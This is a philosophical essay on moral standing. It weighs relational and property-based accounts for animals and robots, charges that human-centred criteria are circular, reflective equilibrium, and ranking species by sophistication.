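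Aaltola's reason for choosing this feature is problematic. She says that morality rests largely on empathy, that we value beings with whom we can identify, and that we can identify with anything that has experiences. But people struggle to identify with many animals that have experiences, and easily identify with cartoon characters, which have none. We might feel no empathy for the faceless creature in pain. If its moral status depends on its having experiences, that lack of empathy is our own failing. Aaltola seems to want to say this, since she adds that people have to cultivate empathy. But if its status depends on our ability to identify with it, the creature has to meet a human standard after all. Empathy is better understood as one way of finding out that a being has a point of view than as the reason that having one matters.

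The critics' objection is stronger against arguments that grade beings by how human they are. Plumwood can fairly ask Singer why cognitive ability should set the scale in his "more graduated view". He could appeal to what a being with plans loses by dying, which doesn't depend on its resemblance to humans, but he would then have to take other kinds of loss just as seriously, including any that humans are badly placed to imagine. The objection also applies to campaigners who want protection for an ape because it can learn signs, since an ape that never learns one can be just as miserable in a cage.

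It is harder to show that beginning from the human case is wrong. Rodman's sea mammals suggest a way to test this. Imagine a dolphin philosopher who takes the standing of dolphins for granted and wonders whether humans matter too. If she decides that dolphins matter because they can find their way by sonar, she will exclude humans and make the mistake that Rodman attributed to Singer. If she decides that they matter because they can suffer, she will include humans, and a human who reasoned in the same way would include her. The two philosophers would then recognize the same beings despite having started from different species. They would probably disagree if they went on to rank the value of lives, the human by plans for the future and the dolphin by something we have no word for.

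## The relational alternative: standing comes from how we relate to others

The human philosopher and the dolphin philosopher each decide which feature makes their own kind matter and then ask who else has it. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, and David Gunkel, who teaches in Illinois, object to this procedure whichever feature is used. They hold that moral standing arises from relations between beings, and that nobody can determine it by examining a being in isolation. They have defended this relational approach for more than a decade, mostly in debates about robots, and also apply it to animals and ecosystems.

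Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call the procedure they reject the "properties approach". In slightly different words from theirs, it runs:

1. Having property P is enough for moral status S.
2. This entity has P.
3. So it has S.

The shared-feature argument is a version of this that uses humans to identify P. The three lines don't mention humans, and someone could choose P another way.

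Gunkel and Coeckelbergh question each premise. Their first doubt is about how anyone knows which property counts. Philosophers have proposed reason, sentience, life and more, and even those who defend the properties approach against its relational critics disagree. For example, *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, criteria on which a dog would rank low. People who name the same property can also mean different things by it. Barrow's *Thinking unwise* cites two definitions of autonomy. One counts a system as autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to something else, which an alarm clock can perhaps do. The other also requires the system to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience.

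The second doubt is about how anyone can know whether a particular being has the property. Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask exactly why a given AI system lacks sentience.

Both doubts concern what we can know. People disagreed for a long time about the cause of cholera, though it was a bacterium all along. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, similarly distinguishes what we have good grounds to believe about a being from what is true of it. He thinks scientists can investigate whether a fish or a machine feels pain by studying its behaviour and inner structure, and that how we decide to respond to it is not evidence. The first doubt is harder to answer, because no experiment could show which property matters morally. But the relational approach also rests on a moral claim, that relations give beings standing, and we can equally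 ask how anyone knows that.

### Responding first and finding reasons afterwards

Suppose a couple take in a lamb whose mother has rejected it. They name it and bottle-feed it, and within a week they tell visitors how clever and affectionate it is. They couldn't eat it any more than they could eat their cat. If someone asks why, they mention its cleverness, though the lamb they ate at Easter was probably just as clever.

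Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that this is how people normally arrive at judgments about moral standing. We meet another being, respond to it as someone or as something, and afterwards "find" the properties that justify our response. They describe this as reversing the usual relation between "is" and "ought". On the properties approach, what a being is determines how we ought to treat it. On theirs, how we have already decided to treat it determines what we take it to be. (The contrast is a little unfair to the properties approach, since line 1 is a moral claim and nobody derives it from the facts alone.)

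This is a convincing description of the couple. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, agrees that people probably don't decide how to treat a being by first listing its mental properties, but he denies that this makes the properties unimportant. A juror may feel sure that a defendant is guilty as soon as he walks in, and only later find evidence for it, but whether her verdict is right still depends on what he did. Similarly, the couple may have noticed the lamb's affection only because they had grown fond of it, but the affection could still be a good reason not to kill it, and would also have been a reason not to kill the lamb they ate.

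The two philosophers reached this position by different routes. Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. In his view, when I meet another person, their face makes a demand on me before I know anything about them, and I have to respond, even if only by looking away. Levinas had humans in mind, but Gunkel deliberately extends the idea, writing that "anything might take on a face", including an animal or a robot.

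Coeckelbergh argues that we can ascribe moral status to a being only because social relations, language and technology have already shaped how we see it. Coeckelbergh (2014) applies this to machines. Someone who calls a robot "just a machine" thinks she is reporting a fact, but on his account she is also repeating a distinction her culture taught her to draw. He draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of words to a shared form of life. More recently he has argued that statements about moral status help to create it, much as a declaration of rights helps to create the rights it lists.

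These accounts partly conflict. For Levinas, whom Gunkel follows, a being's moral demand on us comes before we classify it, while for Coeckelbergh, language and habit have already classified whatever we meet. A farmhand who has learned to think of pigs as units of production, for example, may never feel that demand. Gunkel's account therefore better explains how a being can surprise us into caring about it, while Coeckelbergh's better explains why this happens so rarely.

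Both think that if standing doesn't depend on a fixed list of traits, a being doesn't have to resemble us to have it, and "humans need not be the moral reference point". They add that the relational approach makes us look at ourselves as well as at the beings we judge. In the terms used for the shared-feature argument, they give up the human as starting case and as standard, but it is less clear that they give up the human as judge.

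### A household robot and a stray dog

One of Gunkel's examples is Jibo, a "family robot" whose advertising placed it between a thing and a member of the family. In an imagined household, a robot of this kind turns towards whoever is speaking and calls the children by name, and the children say goodnight to it. A thin stray dog that nobody in the street has named or fed sleeps behind the garden wall.

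Someone using the properties approach first chooses a property, such as sentience. The dog very probably feels pain, so it has moral standing. Nothing suggests that the robot feels anything, and its cheerful voice is good evidence only of what its designers wanted. The robot therefore has no standing, although new evidence could change that. The children's affection for the robot and the neighbours' indifference to the dog don't affect either verdict.

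The relational approach starts with people's affection for the robot and their indifference to the dog. The robot has a name and spends evenings with the family, and on this view that gives it some claim to consideration, whatever is going on inside it. The dog has hardly any relationship with anyone. On a crude reading, the robot therefore has standing and the dog does not, which would be a very bad result.

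Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have better answers than this. One of the children might open the back gate and find the dog looking at her. On Gunkel's account, that encounter already calls for a response, before she has thought about the dog's nervous system. Coeckelbergh would ask why nobody had responded sooner. The word "stray" defines the dog by its lack of an owner, and the wall keeps it out of sight. In their joint chapter, they criticise industrial farming on similar grounds, because it defines animals as raw materials and so turns each of them from a "who" into a "what".

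This is the most useful part of the relational approach, because it helps explain how a street of kind people can live beside a hungry dog. But it also suggests that they have failed the dog, and the approach doesn't easily explain why. Nobody has failed the vacuum cleaner, which has no name either. The obvious difference is that the dog is hungry and can suffer, and it would be just as hungry if the child never opened the gate.

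### Whether anything goes

Müller thinks the relational approach makes moral standing a matter of whim. He reconstructs it as the principle that if I feel responsible for something, it has moral status. He likes good pencils and wants himself and others to treat them with care. By that principle, pencils have moral status, which he calls "pretty close to absurd". He doesn't think replacing "I" with "we" helps. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs, but it couldn't expect them to conclude that pencils matter for their own sake. He also thinks a society that decided red-haired women had no moral status would be wrong.

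Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, adds the examples of a child's security blanket and the volleyball that the castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* discusses the general worry that undemanding theories give moral status to things that plainly lack it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that "relative" need not mean "arbitrary". They borrow the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott's definition, in which relativism describes a society that must establish its standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. They also appeal to ethical pluralism, which combines shared norms with different ways of interpreting and applying them. Coeckelbergh argues that once a community has established a being's moral status, this becomes a social fact that no individual can wish away. The community's language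 also limits which claims about moral status make sense.

This answers the pencil example, since Müller's fondness for pencils is his own and no community has agreed to it, but it doesn't answer the example of the red-haired women. For centuries, it was a social fact in many places that slaves were property. The fact was very stable, because courts enforced it and the claim that a slave had rights made little sense to many slaveholders. An abolitionist who made that claim was saying that her society was mistaken. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh clearly want to be on her side, since they hope their approach will disrupt colonial and patriarchal power. They can describe her as helping to establish a new standard, but most of us think she was already right while her society still accepted slavery.

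Kęstutis Mosakas, another critic, objects that pluralists normally accept several basic values, while Gunkel rejects any fixed criteria. Barrow reports this objection and turns it into a dilemma: Gunkel needs a criterion to tell us which responses are better than others, but if he doesn't tell us, he is a relativist after all. Gunkel could perhaps say that the better response attends more closely to the other being. That is plausible, but attention helps only if there is something about the being to get right.

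Barrow also asks how a family could condemn a visitor for mistreating their Jibo if the visitor has no relationship with it. The same question arises in a real case, in which soldiers grew attached to a military robot called Boomer and gave it two medals and a funeral. Someone who had never served with Boomer might see it as one of many machines of the same model.

Müller explains such cases by what he calls *derived* moral status. Stepping on someone's teddy bear is wrong because of what it does to the owner. Likewise, the visitor who kicks Jibo wrongs the family, and anyone who mocked Boomer's funeral would wrong the soldiers. Regan rejected this kind of indirect duty view for dogs, but it seems right for teddy bears and may well be right for Jibo. If the visitor went outside and kicked the stray, though, he would wrong the dog even though it has no owner.

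### Whether the properties return

Sætra's second objection is that the relational approach is really a version of the properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. The children say goodnight to the robot and not to the toaster because the robot answers. Sætra's example is Paro, a robotic seal. If a patient's relationship with one Paro gives it standing, the identical Paro in the next room has none. If every Paro has standing because people *can* form relationships with it, then standing depends on a property, the ability to attract human affection. Abootaleb Safdari makes a similar charge against Coeckelbergh, whose version he calls "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach it was meant to replace.

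Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, only to change the role properties play. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, an early statement of the view, Coeckelbergh proposed that we rely on a being's features as we experience them in a relationship, rather than require certainty about its real features. The joint chapter defends this with Kant's idea that we have access only to how things appear to us, not to things in themselves. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh therefore reverse Sætra's objection, suggesting that the properties approach was always a disguised relational one. In their view, its defenders respond to a being, project properties onto it, and then mistake those properties for the cause of their response.

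The Kantian argument proves too much. Even if all our knowledge is of appearances, we can still find out that an appearance misled us. Occasionally a patient wakes during an operation while a muscle relaxant prevents her from moving or speaking. She appears unconscious to the surgical team, and they treat her as if she were. They learn that she was in pain only when she tells them afterwards. Her pain mattered during the operation, even though it did not appear to anyone else and played no part in how they related to her.

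Appearances can also lead us to grant standing too readily, especially when somebody profits from them. Sætra points out that designers now give robots the traits that encourage people to bond with them. On a relational account, a company could then create moral standing by improving a product's voice, and perhaps use the owner's attachment to keep them subscribed. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI creates problems for both relational and trait-based accounts of human moral status.

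The relational approach has a more modest use. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) argues that regulators should assess the relationships that companion chatbots create, and it explicitly does not claim that current AI systems are conscious. It cites Italy's 2023 ban on the companion app Replika, which followed reports of emotional dependence and grief among users, and a lawsuit against Character.ai after the death of a fourteen-year-old. These cases are good reasons to pay attention to relationships with machines. But the people harmed were the users, whose moral standing nobody doubts, so the cases don't show that a relationship gives the machine any standing.

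### Who does the relating

Barrow's main argument is that the relational approach is itself human-centred. Gunkel had complained that humans write the rules for membership of the moral community and then act as "both judge and jury". Barrow replies that Gunkel removes the written rules but leaves humans as the judge. A human meets the robot or the dog and then considers whether the relationship is of a kind that matters. Humans also largely control whether a relationship develops, since the family can let the stray in or leave it behind the wall.

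A reviewer of Gunkel's *Robot Rights* for an LSE blog also observed that the encounter still requires a human subject to experience it. Coeckelbergh himself, reviewing an earlier book by Gunkel, remarked that Gunkel wanted to avoid human domination but thought it was "up to us to decide". Sætra adds that these relationships are strangely one-sided. Writers on care ethics usually expect some reciprocity, but here what happens in the robot, if anything, seems to make no difference.

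Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could accept much of this, since some human has to do the judging when humans decide how to act. Barrow admits that they could concede the point and keep their theory. But they would then have to withdraw their claim to have escaped anthropocentrism, or at least explain which kind they have escaped. Sætra thinks they do avoid human chauvinism, because they don't assume that humans are worth more than anything else.

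However, the relational approach gives the human judge more power than the approach it replaces. If someone who bases moral status on sentience says that a stray dog doesn't matter, she can be wrong, because the dog either feels pain or doesn't, whatever she thinks. If standing arises from how people respond, their response helps to make the verdict true. Müller similarly says that giving robots moral status once they meet the criteria seems less speciesist than letting it depend on how humans decide to respond. The problem is even clearer with an animal that no human ever meets, such as a seal on a remote island. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh allow that relations with beings other than humans can matter, so they could appeal to the seal's relations with other seals, but a seal alone on its island would suffer just as much from an infected wound.

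### Capacities and relations together

Relationships may still affect what we owe animals. In *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, Delon begins with three groups of mice. People name pet mice and treat them as companions, handle laboratory mice carefully before killing them, and poison the mice that get into their kitchens. The mice have much the same capacities, so a moral individualist will suspect we are being inconsistent. Delon agrees that some of this treatment is wrong, but he doesn't think all differences in treatment based on relationships are arbitrary.

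Delon keeps line 1 of the properties approach in a modified form. Only a being with interests can have moral status, so the family's robot would presumably have none if it has no experiences. But once a being has interests, Delon thinks its relations and circumstances help determine which duties we owe it.

Moral individualists such as McMahan accept that a father has special reasons to look after his own child. They call these reasons *agent-relative*, meaning that they apply only to particular people, and they think moral status has to rest on *agent-neutral* reasons, which apply to everyone. They hold that relationships give only agent-relative reasons and so cannot affect moral status. Delon disagrees and offers two ways in which a relational fact can give everyone a reason.

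One is vulnerability. A vase is fragile because of what it is made of, so an exact copy would be equally fragile anywhere. Vulnerability is different, because it depends on surroundings. Take two identical dogs, one asleep in a kitchen and the other abandoned beside a motorway. The second is far more vulnerable, although nothing inside the dogs differs, and anyone driving past has a reason to help it. Domesticated animals are often vulnerable in this way because people have made them dependent. (Delon also mentions the Oncomouse, which scientists engineered to develop cancer, but this is a poor example, since the tendency is in its genes and an exact copy would share it.)

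The other is what Delon calls reasonable partiality. He adopted his cat after rescuing her, and she now depends on him, so he owes her more than he owes other cats. Only he has this duty, but if he neglects her he wrongs *her*, and anyone can see that he does. His special duty also gives everyone else a duty, since they have reasons not to obstruct his care for her and sometimes to support it, just as a society should help parents look after their children.

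Delon still accepts that like cases must be treated alike, so two animals can have different moral claims only if they differ in some other respect. He thinks this difference may lie in their history or situation. A defender of equal consideration might reply that Delon has described the same moral status in different circumstances. On this view, both dogs have an equal claim not to suffer, and the one beside the motorway needs more help to avoid it. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Delon uses "moral status" for the whole set of duties we owe a being, while others use it for whatever entitles the being to any duties at all. The example of his cat supports him better, because equal consideration of interests would not by itself explain why he should feed his own cat before a neighbour's that was just as hungry and helpless.

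On Delon's view, the stray behind the wall matters because it can suffer, and its claim on passers-by is more urgent because nobody looks after it. This conclusion was hard to reach on the relational approach. If the family took the dog in, they would owe it more than they owe other dogs, and abandoning it again would be worse than never having taken it in.

Delon also limits which relationships can count by requiring partiality to be reasonable, so disgust or convenience is not enough to reduce what we owe an animal. "Pest" describes a relation between a mouse and the owner of a kitchen. That relation may give the owner a reason to block the holes in the skirting board, but a slow poison will hurt the mouse as much as it would hurt a pet.

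## Is it circular to measure other beings by human features?

Slowly poisoning a mouse matters because the mouse can feel it. But people learned to care about pain from their own pain and other people's, and some critics of extensionism think this reasoning is circular. Their objection is that humans examine themselves to find out what makes a being matter and then check whether the mouse has the same feature, so humans will probably do well on the test because they based it on themselves.

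An argument is circular if its premises assume its conclusion. The shared-feature argument isn't circular as it stands, because none of its premises assumes that the mouse matters. Any circularity must come from how people arrive at the premises. They might choose the feature F from a list of human traits, keep it only if it gives the right answer about humans, or look for it in other beings by the signs it has in humans. An argument can have one of these faults without the others.

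The *selection charge* concerns where the candidates for F come from:

1. People look for F among the features that humans have.
2. So whichever feature they choose, humans will have it.
3. Other beings will have it only if they resemble humans in that respect.
4. So the choice of F favours humans from the start.

The *verdict charge* concerns which candidates survive:

1. Philosophers reject any candidate for F that leaves some humans without standing.
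2. So the candidate that survives will give standing to all humans.
3. So it can't support the claim that all humans have standing, because they used that claim to choose it.

The *measurement charge* concerns evidence:

1. People judge whether a being has F by the signs that go with F in humans.
2. A being could have F without showing those signs.
3. So the tests detect likeness to humans and not F itself.

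### Features from a human list

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley collected about thirty features that might explain why only humans matter. (Val Routley later published as Val Plumwood.) They pictured morality as a club and set three conditions for a rule that would admit only humans: all properly functioning humans, including infants, must have the feature; no non-human may have it; and it must explain why members may use everyone outside the club as mere instruments.

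In their judgment, no feature on the list meets all three conditions. Tool use meets none of them. Having a mental life fails because other animals have one too. The ability to laugh at oneself may be exclusively human, but some humans lack it, and it is hard to see why lacking a sense of humour should make a being available for any use we like. The same goes for the ability to learn English, which they included to show how easy it is to find a distinguishing feature that explains nothing.

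The Routleys suspected that people choose such features because humans are good at them. They asked why the test should be rationality, in the sense of doing logic, rather than finding one's way with a map or mixing concrete, which is more conspicuous in modern life than reasoning. Paul Taylor makes a similar complaint in *Etica del respeto a la naturaleza*, the Spanish translation of a 1981 essay. A cheetah that ran no faster than a human would starve, so speed is a mark of superiority if we judge by what is good for cheetahs. Monkeys climb better than humans, though humans may be better at mathematics. People value mathematics more because of its place in human civilisation, and Taylor thinks that using this preference to prove human superiority begs the question.

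These are good objections to someone who wants F to admit only humans. But an extensionist doesn't need the Routleys' second condition, and the selection charge is much weaker without it. Line 2 is true, since humans have any feature taken from a list of human features, but this shows only that humans pass. Such a list is also largely a list of animal features. Mice, like humans, get thirsty, sleep and feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard observes that much of what people demand from one another, such as respect for their wish to avoid pain, comes from their animal nature and not from their rational nature.

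Where someone learns that a feature matters doesn't have to be part of why it matters. A girl who burns her hand on a stove learns that burns hurt and that being hurt is bad. She learns this from a human hand, but the fact that the hand is human is not part of what made the burn bad.

From 1889 to 1960, for example, the metre was defined as the distance between two lines on a particular platinum-iridium bar near Paris. A carpenter who measured a table in metres was comparing it with that bar through a long chain of copies. But the table's length did not consist in its likeness to the bar, and a table did not have to contain platinum to be long. When an international conference redefined the metre in 1960 by the wavelength of a certain kind of light, the lengths of tables did not change.

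This illustration has a limit. The metre is a convention, so a slightly longer bar would have done just as well, whereas nobody can make suffering matter by convention. The bar shows that a reference case need not be part of what people use it to measure, but it doesn't show that anyone who starts from humans has picked the right feature.

To avoid circularity, we have to justify choosing sentience without referring to humans. Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance* offers a way to do this. Like Singer's argument about the kicked stone, it relies on the claim that only sentient beings can be better or worse off. The argument isn't circular, but Paul Taylor, like Goodpaster, would reject that claim because he thinks trees can be better or worse off too. The dispute then shifts from who matters to what counts as harm, which people still have to decide by judgment.

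The objection about how the features were selected is still partly right. If some animal has a good that no human has ever had, that good won't be on the list, and nobody will think to test for it. A bird that senses the earth's magnetic field, for example, may enjoy or suffer something in doing so that humans have no word for. This doesn't discredit the features on the list, but it is a reason to be careful about concluding that a being with none of them doesn't matter.

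### Keeping the answer that all humans count

The verdict charge fairly describes what many philosophers do. They start with verdicts about which beings have moral status and then look for a theory that fits them, a method that needs justification. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, a theory that fits ordinary intuitions would have to give full moral status to ordinary adults, small infants and most or all cognitively impaired adults, give at least partial status to most mammals, and stay neutral between species. The chapter adds that it isn't clear that any current unified theory does all this.

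Most of the proposed features come in degrees, which leaves plenty of room for adjustment. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory needs to justify both which property gives a being status and how much of it the being must have. Suppose someone proposes self-awareness and sets the threshold at the level of a two-year-old child. If she then learns that crows reach it too, she can accept the crows or raise the threshold. If she raises it, the two-year-old no longer qualifies, and she will need a special provision to include the child.

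One reply is that ethics has no other way to proceed. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgments of some kind. In this method, people start from the judgments they are most confident of, look for principles that would account for them, and revise whichever seems less credible when the two conflict. The judgments and principles are in reflective equilibrium when they no longer conflict.

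The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this procedure for logic before John Rawls made it famous in ethics. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes a passage in which he says that we justify particular inferences by general rules and the rules by the inferences we accept. If a rule leads to an inference we can't accept, we amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we won't give up, we reject the inference. Goodman admitted that this is a circle but called it "a virtuous one".

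Suppose a man believes that all humans matter morally, that pigs don't, and that reason is what makes a being matter. A newborn baby can't reason, so he has to give up one of these beliefs. He is surer that the baby matters than that reason is required, so he tries sentience instead. By that standard the baby matters, but so do pigs. He may try other features, but each one either excludes the baby or seems to him irrelevant to why it is wrong to hurt anyone, so he changes his mind about pigs. His reasoning isn't viciously circular, because he used his starting beliefs to choose a principle, then gave up one of those beliefs because of it.

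The principles also have support beyond his verdicts on particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from judgments about particular situations to abstract conditions on any moral view. The man was probably confident that like cases deserve like treatment long before he thought about pigs, and that conviction did as much to change his mind as the case of the baby did.

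John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in *Circularity* that finding a circle is an objection only if the critic also shows that this particular circle does harm. He thinks the circles in a mature science are benign. The first claim can be applied to ethics more safely than the second, because we can test a moral theory only against more judgments, which may all share the same bias, whereas we can test a scientific theory against measurements that may contradict it.

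Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett showed in 1980 that people's rules and inferences can agree and still both be mistaken, even in reasoning about chance. Many people expect a coin that has come up heads five times to come up tails next, and they accept the rule behind this expectation when someone states it. A slaveholder's principles and verdicts could have agreed in the same way. Singer and other philosophers distrust reflective equilibrium for this reason, since it gives weight to convictions that may be only inherited prejudice.

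As a partial safeguard, Rawls wanted to use only *considered* judgments, and he set aside those that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The man with the pig eats bacon, so he stands to gain from his conviction that pigs don't matter, and he should have set it aside before he began. His conviction that babies matter is more trustworthy, because he has little to gain from it now. The safeguard won't remove every prejudice, but it gives us reason to trust some starting convictions about humans and animals more than others.

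Rawls also held that no judgment is in principle immune to revision. Most people treat the judgment that all humans matter as immune, and where they do, the verdict charge is correct. A theory chosen because it includes every human can't be evidence that every human should be included. An extensionist can concede this with little damage to her argument, since she never tried to prove that humans matter. She took it as agreed and asked what else follows. The concession is more damaging for someone who presents a theory as the *foundation* of human equality after rejecting every theory that failed to support it.

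Whether animals are granted moral status depends on which verdict people protect. "All humans count" corresponds to the Routleys' first condition, and it is a premise of the argument from marginal cases, which extends moral status to animals. "Only humans count" corresponds to their second condition, and anyone who protects it will reject any criterion that an animal turns out to meet. In 1960, when many scientists still defined humans as the animal that makes tools, Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees strip twigs and use them to fish for termites. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human.

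Redefining a term may be honest, since perhaps nobody had thought carefully about what a tool was. Hayward (1997), in *Anthropocentrism*, separates such corrections from what he calls human chauvinism, a disposition to specify the relevant differences in ways that invariably favour humans. A chauvinist may give language or reason as his criterion, but no evidence that an animal has it would ever satisfy him. Hayward compares this to moving the goal posts. He admits that it is hard to prove in any one case, because a chauvinist and someone honestly refining a definition may write the same sentence. The pattern shows only over several redefinitions.

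### Reading the signs

Even if pain is the right feature and nobody chose it to get a particular result, people may still look for it in the wrong way. Tollon (2020), in *The artificial view*, makes this criticism of the theory that only beings with biological sentience can be moral patients. The theory has no clear criterion for sentience, so people rely on intuition, and he argues that their intuitions include creatures that look like us and exclude those that don't. His main example is fish, which most people can't hear and whose faces don't change in any way they recognise.

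The human case can help to correct this. Some people are born with paralysed facial muscles. They can't grimace, but they say that burns hurt, and nobody doubts them. A grimace is therefore a sign of pain in most humans, not a part of pain, so its absence in a fish proves very little. Researchers can use human cases alone to work out which signs merely accompany a feature and which are more closely connected with it. They can't do this for every sign, because only humans can report their pain in words, and a sign that accompanies pain in all of them may not do so in an octopus.

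People who make the measurement charge also assume that the tests have something real to measure. Anyone who says that people have overlooked the pain of fish implies that the pain existed and mattered all along. Hayward gives the example of anglers who defend their sport on the ground that fish don't suffer. Showing that they do is enough to refute the anglers. Bias is a reason to improve the tests, but not a reason to think that pain was the wrong thing to test for.

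### Taking humans away

The metre was once defined by a metal bar, but objects still had length after the bar was retired as the standard. We can try a similar test on each feature proposed as a basis for moral status by asking whether it would still matter if no human had it. If it would, being human is not a hidden part of the reason for choosing it; otherwise, people have been using the feature as a marker of their own species.

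For *sentience*, imagine a race of humans who can think and talk but have never felt anything. They keep dogs that feel pain just as real dogs do. Having never been hurt, these people would find it very hard to learn what is wrong with scalding a dog. But the scalding would be just as bad for the dog, and its pain would matter even though they lacked one way of finding that out.

The time before humans existed already provides part of this test. Paul Taylor pictures the time since the first algae as the length of a football pitch, with mammals occupying the last third and *Homo sapiens* the last fifteen centimetres. For most of the time mammals have existed, then, there were no humans, and some of those animals presumably lay for days with broken legs. Williams would say that their pain could be important only from somebody's point of view. The animals had a point of view, and we can judge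 from ours that their pain was bad for them without supposing that it mattered to the universe.

Sentience passes this test, but being alive may pass it too. Taylor also imagines the last man, woman and child disappearing from the earth. Wild plants and animals would still have a good of their own, and most of them would be better off. If a tree's good matters at all, it seems to matter whether or not humans exist. We can't use the test to choose between Taylor and Singer, because it shows only whether a feature depends on humanity, not whether the feature deserves any moral weight.

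Rational agency also passes this test. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses Jeff McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental powers of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Most people would want to give it the moral status of a ten-year-old. If all humans then lost those powers, so that only the superchimp could make plans and understand a promise, tricking it or forcing it to abandon its plans would still wrong it in a way that a being without plans cannot be wronged. Kant's theory therefore does not base moral status on reason merely because humans have it.

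It doesn't follow that reason is the only thing that matters. In the same story, the superchimp might wonder whether it may perform painful experiments on the humans, who can no longer reason but still scream. If rational agency were necessary for moral status, the experiments would not wrong them, and very few people will accept that when they imagine being one of those humans. So reason matters for its own sake in some dealings, but requiring it for moral status looks much more like a rule that people like because they meet it.

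*Language* divides in the same way. If whales could talk and humans couldn't, ship noise that drowned out the whales' conversations would deprive them of something valuable. Language creates interests, such as an interest in hearing the truth, and those interests would count whoever had them. But it is hard to see why talking should protect the whales from harpoons if the humans had no protection, since a harpoon doesn't hurt less when its victim can't talk.

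The charge of circularity is strongest against *human-typical intelligence*, the particular mixture of abilities that normal humans have, such as being good at puzzles, sums and conversation but poor at following a scent. We can ask whether pain would matter without humans because pain can be described without mentioning them, but this mixture can only be described by reference to humans. Without humans, nobody would have a reason to pick out these abilities in these proportions, just as we have no reason to single out the mixture typical of otters. Some of the abilities may matter separately. For example, any being with plans can have them frustrated, whatever its species. But a scale that ranks a chimpanzee above a pig because the chimpanzee does better on tasks designed for children treats likeness to humans as valuable in itself.

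### Ranking by sophistication

Many philosophers who grant animals moral status because they are sentient then rank them by something closer to human-typical intelligence. Gary Steiner, in *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005), finds this ranking in both Singer and Regan, often against their intentions. He argues that both fought human prejudice but measured moral worth by how complex a being's inner life is, and animals compare badly with humans on that measure.

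His best evidence is a case Regan imagined, in which a lifeboat holds four normal adults and a dog, all about the same weight, and will sink unless one goes overboard. Regan had argued that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, but he thought the dog should go. Death is a harm to the extent that it takes away opportunities for satisfaction, he reasoned, and any of the humans would lose more. He added that the numbers make no difference, so it would be right to throw out a million dogs to save the four people.

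Regan's principle passes the test of taking humans away. Losing opportunities for satisfaction would be bad for dogs in a world without people. What the principle doesn't obviously support is the million. If each dog loses *something* by dying, a million such losses ought at some point to add up to more than one human's, unless human satisfactions are of a kind that no quantity of a dog's could match. (Regan refused to add up harms to different individuals in this way, but he still had to say that the loss to any one human was so much greater than the loss to any one dog.)

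To show that some pleasures are of a higher kind, John Stuart Mill proposed asking people who know both kinds, and he expected them to prefer the pleasures of the intellect to those of the body. This works fairly well for comparing poetry with food. It can't work for comparing a human life with a dog's, because no one has lived both. The only available judges are humans, who know poetry but not what it is like to follow a fox across a field by smell. A dog couldn't make the comparison either, because it has no experience of poetry.

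Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?*, defends ranking species with an argument from James Anderson that seems to avoid comparing the worth of different capacities. Plants grow and maintain themselves, pigs can also enjoy their health, and humans can do all of this and reason as well. On this view, a human is "swine-plus", with everything that a pig has and something more, so we can say that Socrates is superior to a pig without deciding that reasoning is a higher capacity than feeling.

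This solution requires the capacities to nest inside each other, which they do, at least roughly, for plants and pigs. But a bat finds its way by echoes and some birds sense magnetic fields, and most humans can do neither, so a human doesn't have all of a bat's capacities plus some more. Schmidtz answers Taylor's cheetah example by saying that speed is only a difference of degree, while a sentient chimpanzee and a tree differ in kind. That is a good answer about the cheetah but not about the bat, because sonar is a different kind of capacity from any sense that most of us use. To put humans above bats, we would have to say that reason is worth more than sonar, and the argument was meant to avoid that judgment.

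Schmidtz is right, though, that refusing to rank living things has strange results. If they all have equal worth, it is hard to explain why killing a cow is worse than killing a potato, or why a researcher with a choice should experiment on a mouse rather than a chimpanzee. French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, suggests that such priorities need not express anyone's superiority. He would rank beings by how wide a range of vulnerabilities and needs they have. Schmidtz objects that we don't call a millionaire more vulnerable than a pauper just because the millionaire has more to lose. He adds that losing a complex capacity can matter only if the capacity already mattered.

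We can use the example of the millionaire to put French's idea better. A fire that destroys his house may do more damage than one that destroys the pauper's. The greater damage matters in deciding which fire to put out, but it doesn't make him a higher grade of person. In the same way, a chimpanzee may lose more than a mouse in a year of solitary confinement, because it misses its companions and remembers them. That is a reason to spare the chimpanzee, based on what confinement does to each animal and not on which is more like us. If both were kept on a concrete floor instead, an animal that depends on digging might lose more than the chimpanzee.

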